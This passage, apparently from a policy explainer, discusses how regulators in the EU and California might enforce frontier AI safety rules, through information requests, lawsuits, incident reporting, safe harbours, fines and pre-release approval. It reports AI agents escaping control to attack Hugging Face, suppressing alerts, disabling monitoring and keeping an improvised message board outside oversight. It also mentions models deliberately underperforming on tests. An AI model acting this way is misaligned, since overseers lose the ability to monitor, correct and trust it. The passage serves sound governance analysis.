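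A second test can help, but how the regulator should use it depends on the decision. Suppose the second test is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Stopping every model that fails either test suits release decisions, because only 0.5% of the models released are then dangerous, though the regulator also stops 171 harmless ones. Acting only against models that fail both tests suits accusations, because 88% of those models are dangerous, though the regulator misses 36 of the 100 dangerous models. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because a model that deliberately underperforms in one test will probably do so in the other.

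All these figures depend on how many of the models are dangerous, which nobody knows. If half of the 1,000 models were dangerous, 18% of those that pass the better test would be dangerous. A pass therefore becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, even if the test stays equally good at catching dangerous ones.

### The European Commission's first requests

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. One set asked about the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced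 models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

The Commission makes these requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand any documentation it needs to check compliance with the general duties in Article 53 and the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches the duties themselves.

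If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. This power matters even if the Office rarely uses it. Heron's developer might be tempted to report only its most flattering test, but the Office could disprove an inflated claim by running its own.

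The Office can also act on complaints, so it doesn't have to rely on what developers volunteer. According to Mondaq, a business that builds on someone else's model can file a complaint about the developer, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. The company that sold the clinic its Heron-based booking assistant could file such a complaint.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office had opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

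*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes claims under two areas of law that are much more general than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The state had already said that the security breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and no public case under SB 53's penalty provisions seems to have emerged by December.

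The state argues that the harm was avoidable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office also says OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on any of this. Pusateri makes a fair point about how common such incidents are, but other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI misled the public.

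The investigation has already produced evidence that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew about. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks.

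General laws like these have an advantage over SB 53 because the state doesn't have to fit an incident into one of four narrow categories, but they give developers less warning of what the law requires. Published safety frameworks could reduce that problem, since a court can compare a specific public promise with what the company did, whichever law the state sues under.

### Who chooses the tests

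Heron's developer writes the hacking test, sets the limit of 25 break-ins and decides whether the result counts. An enforcement system that accepts all three choices can check only whether the company is consistent. The arguments for leaving these choices to developers are that they know their models best and that official tests soon become outdated.

California may now take some choices about testing away from developers. On 18 November its governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from state agencies and a panel of four experts. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their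 unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that officials might assign evaluators to companies, and quotes a METR employee who described "soft pressure" on evaluators to stay on good terms with developers.

This division of labour makes sense because a legislature can decide how much danger is acceptable, which is a political question, and leave specialists to update the tests. It would be harder to write a standard that limits danger without depending on a particular test. Such a standard could require that a novice with the model be unable to take over a small company's network, but somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence showed that a model met this requirement.

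### Can a court decide what is state of the art?

The EU requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If the Commission accused Heron's developer of failing to meet that standard, both sides could find experts to support them, and the case might last longer than the model stays on sale.

Courts do apply vague standards, though. They judge whether a surgeon took reasonable care by what competent surgeons did at the time. The Commission could similarly compare Heron's testing with what other developers did in the same quarter. If three of them allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and repeated each test 50 times, while Heron's developer allowed 2 million and ran each test five times, it would have to explain why. The AI Office could get the figures for this comparison through its requests for information.

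The surgeon analogy fails because there are thousands of surgeons and only a few frontier developers. If those few all test badly, a court would judge them against a norm of bad testing. Outside evaluators can partly correct this, because a method that works for AISI shows what was possible. Borderline cases, where a developer had some justification for using an older method, are a more serious problem. Regulators would probably do better to leave those cases alone and pursue developers that ran no serious test or hid the one they ran.

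### Rewards for not looking

California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. A company that barely monitors its agents will therefore have few incidents to report and few deadlines to meet, while a rival that reads every log will file more reports and look worse. Developers have the same incentive to limit capability tests, since a developer that never learns of a danger can't easily breach a promise to act on it.

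The obvious remedy is to require developers to look for incidents, and OpenAI itself has proposed this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

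That definition would cover the breach of Hugging Face, and the word "could" might bring in some failed attempts. It would leave out the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not bypass any security controls. It would also leave out most of what happened inside OpenAI before the breach, such as the agents' improvised message board. OpenAI's proposal improves on the present law, but it omits the events that could have given the most warning.

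*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, goes further and makes seven recommendations. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They would have to preserve specified data, and there would be more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which Hugging Face could not do in July. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events. Developers would then have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and the whole industry would learn from the incident. The brief also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

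GovAI also points to a gap in the EU's rules. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, but the rules do not require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. A company can therefore report an incident to the authorities without helping other companies avoid the same failure.

A duty to monitor is hard to enforce because, when a developer reports no incidents, a regulator can't easily tell whether none occurred or the monitoring missed them. The regulator could test the monitoring by secretly planting 20 harmless but forbidden actions in Heron's logs. If the developer's monitors caught only 6, the regulator would know that a lack of reports from this company is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The result would also help the regulator interpret the company's past reports.

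Employees can also counter a company's deliberate ignorance, because somebody usually knows what it avoided writing down. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The panel's recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. This should help, though people who report a problem only after leaving may be too late to prevent it.

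### When candour becomes evidence

Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own reports. One, from early October, revealed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another, a month later, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Pusateri lists the company's detailed technical reports among its efforts to be transparent. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less.

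But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. If a company cut its reports to avoid being quoted in a complaint, and investigators later obtained the full record, the cuts would strengthen such an allegation. Candour is therefore safer than silence for a developer that expects investigators to see everything, but not for one that doesn't.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a company from certain consequences if it meets stated conditions. It can make candour the better choice in both cases. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which is sensible because a badly drafted one could protect the wrong thing.

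Suppose Heron breaks into a hospital and its developer reports this within two days. A narrow safe harbour would stop the regulator from using the report as evidence to seek a penalty. The hospital could still sue, the regulator could still build a case from other evidence, and the developer would lose the protection if it had lied or known about the weakness for months. A wide safe harbour would protect the developer from any penalty for the break-in itself, even if a reckless test had caused it, as long as the developer reported it promptly.

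The narrow version is better for serious harm, but it may not persuade a nervous company to report, since the regulator can use a report to find other evidence even if it can't use the report itself as evidence. For near misses, nobody has a loss that needs compensating, so there is less reason to keep the threat of penalties, and the public loses little from wider protection.

Federal officials made a similar proposal in November, when they urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. Whether their plan would resemble the narrow or the wide version depends on its conditions, especially whether companies must file a full report to be protected.

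### Too few inspectors and small fines

The AI Office sent requests to dozens of companies within a month of gaining its powers. Reading the replies takes much longer, and checking them requires staff who could earn more at the companies they supervise.

A small agency can still have an effect by checking releases at random. Suppose a regulator repeats the tests for one release in five, and Heron's developer exaggerates the safety of every model it releases. After five releases, there is a 67% chance that the regulator has caught the developer at least once. This assumes that a repeat test exposes the exaggeration, and that the regulator chooses at random instead of always picking the most famous company.

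Random checks deter a company only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company gains by cheating. If Heron's developer saves $7 million by skipping a serious test and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty needs to exceed $35 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that.

The penalties look even smaller compared with revenue. If the developer earns $20 billion a year, it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes and would earn enough to cover New York's maximum for a repeat violation in 79 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. Xinhua reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants in the suit against OpenAI. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it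 might count violations in a way that produces a far larger total.

Besides fines, California is seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and a court order to change how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the money, as could a halt to sales. Anthropic's Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June, and a similar interruption would cost Heron's developer about $1 billion if all its revenue depended on Heron. SB 53's weak point is that its penalties for breaking a promise are small and it does not let the attorney general order a halt to sales.

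### "Trust but verify" and its critics

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the general approach of SB 53. Because companies have much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify their claims. This lets companies adopt better methods without waiting for a new statute.

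ARI objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's first year mostly supports this. The case against OpenAI began with a breach that the victim and the company made public, and the state learned about the 80 incidents by investigating under its general powers.

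In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They disagree with ARI less about what SB 53 lacks than about whether it is a good foundation to build on. They see the law as a source of evidence for later policy, and the governor's panel has drawn on a year of incidents to propose stricter rules. The drawback is that some of this evidence came from attacks on other people's systems.

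### Approval before release

Under a stricter system, the developer would have to satisfy a regulator that Heron was safe enough before releasing it, as a drug company does before selling a new medicine. The burden of proof would no longer fall on those who think the model is dangerous.

Requiring approval before sale is attractive mainly because developers no longer benefit from not knowing their models' risks. A developer that tests badly, or finds nothing because it didn't look, has no evidence to submit and can't sell its model. Deadlines and fines achieve this only indirectly. Approval also happens before the harm, which matters most for open-weight models.

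On the other hand, a regulator that relies on a poor test will approve dangerous models. In the example with weak elicitation, 6.9% of the approved models are dangerous, and each would carry an official endorsement that might make its customers less careful. Approval by an understaffed agency could also delay useful models, including those that defenders need. The strongest objection is that a licence to sell would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led it. An approval system would have to begin with training and internal testing, as the Californian panel's proposal for independent verification at every stage would.

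Regulators who approve products need more than a passing test score. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required offshore oil operators to write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For Heron, the simplest safety case would be that it can't break into well-defended systems. With 31 break-ins out of 50, its developer can't credibly argue that. It would have to claim instead that Heron is safe because its safeguards hold, and then support each part of that claim:

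- An expert needs at least 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak.
- The developer's monitors usually detect and ban an attacker within 20 hours.
- Banned attackers can't easily return under another name.
- Nobody can steal the parameters and run Heron without the safeguards.

Unlike a list of scores, the case lets a critic see which claim is most important to the argument and has the least evidence. Here that is probably the third, for which the developer may have no evidence at all. The case also includes limits beyond which it no longer holds. If someone breaks the safeguards in 10 hours, the developer has to stop relying on it, and nobody has to argue about what the original test score meant.

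However, the company writes its own safety case, and it can write a persuasive one for a conclusion it has already reached. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case. An official review found that the people who produced it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A regulator would need staff or auditors whose job is to attack the argument, and people qualified to do this are scarce.

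The panel proposes emergency shutdowns for the cases that approval misses. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu, officials could stop a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger passed, and the developer could challenge it in court. "Compelling" is a demanding standard. A flag from the better of the two invented tests, which is wrong 53% of the time, would not meet it, and on the public evidence neither would the jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension. California does not have this power yet because the recommendations need legislation.

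### Should states do this at all?

Opposition to state laws on frontier models is less uniform than it appears in political debate. The American Enterprise Institute is a free-market think tank, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation.

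The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and be expensive to produce. The law partly addresses the first concern by letting developers redact both kinds of information. The expense is hard to assess without figures. It is a weaker objection for companies that already publish long system cards and earn over $500 million a year, but a stronger one to the independent testing that California may add.

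In testimony to a hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer raised a broader problem, a "patchwork" of rules. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country and argued that California and New York should not dictate policy for everyone else. Most of these bills have nothing to do with frontier models, and the three states that have acted on frontier models share a definition of an incident. But Thierer is right that a few large states can in effect set national policy, since developers are unlikely to train separate models for each of them.

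In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their own borders. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The US Constitution limits the burdens that a state may place on interstate commerce, and they argue that Congress's failure to act doesn't entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. They think many of the state bills impose costs elsewhere that far outweigh the local benefits.

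This argument gets stronger as the duties get heavier. A requirement to report incidents to California burdens a developer little outside the state. An order to cap the use of AI in designing new models, which the panel also wants the state to be able to issue, would affect customers everywhere. But the benefits also extend beyond California, since an agent that escapes in San Francisco can attack a server in any state.

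Congress could settle the question with a federal law, but until it does, the choice is between state rules and mostly voluntary ones. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). If California then shortens its reporting deadline to 48 hours, as the panel recommends, while New York and Illinois keep 72, a developer can meet the shorter deadline everywhere. But if each state required its own tests before release, with its own pass mark, developers would face the patchwork of rules that critics warn about.
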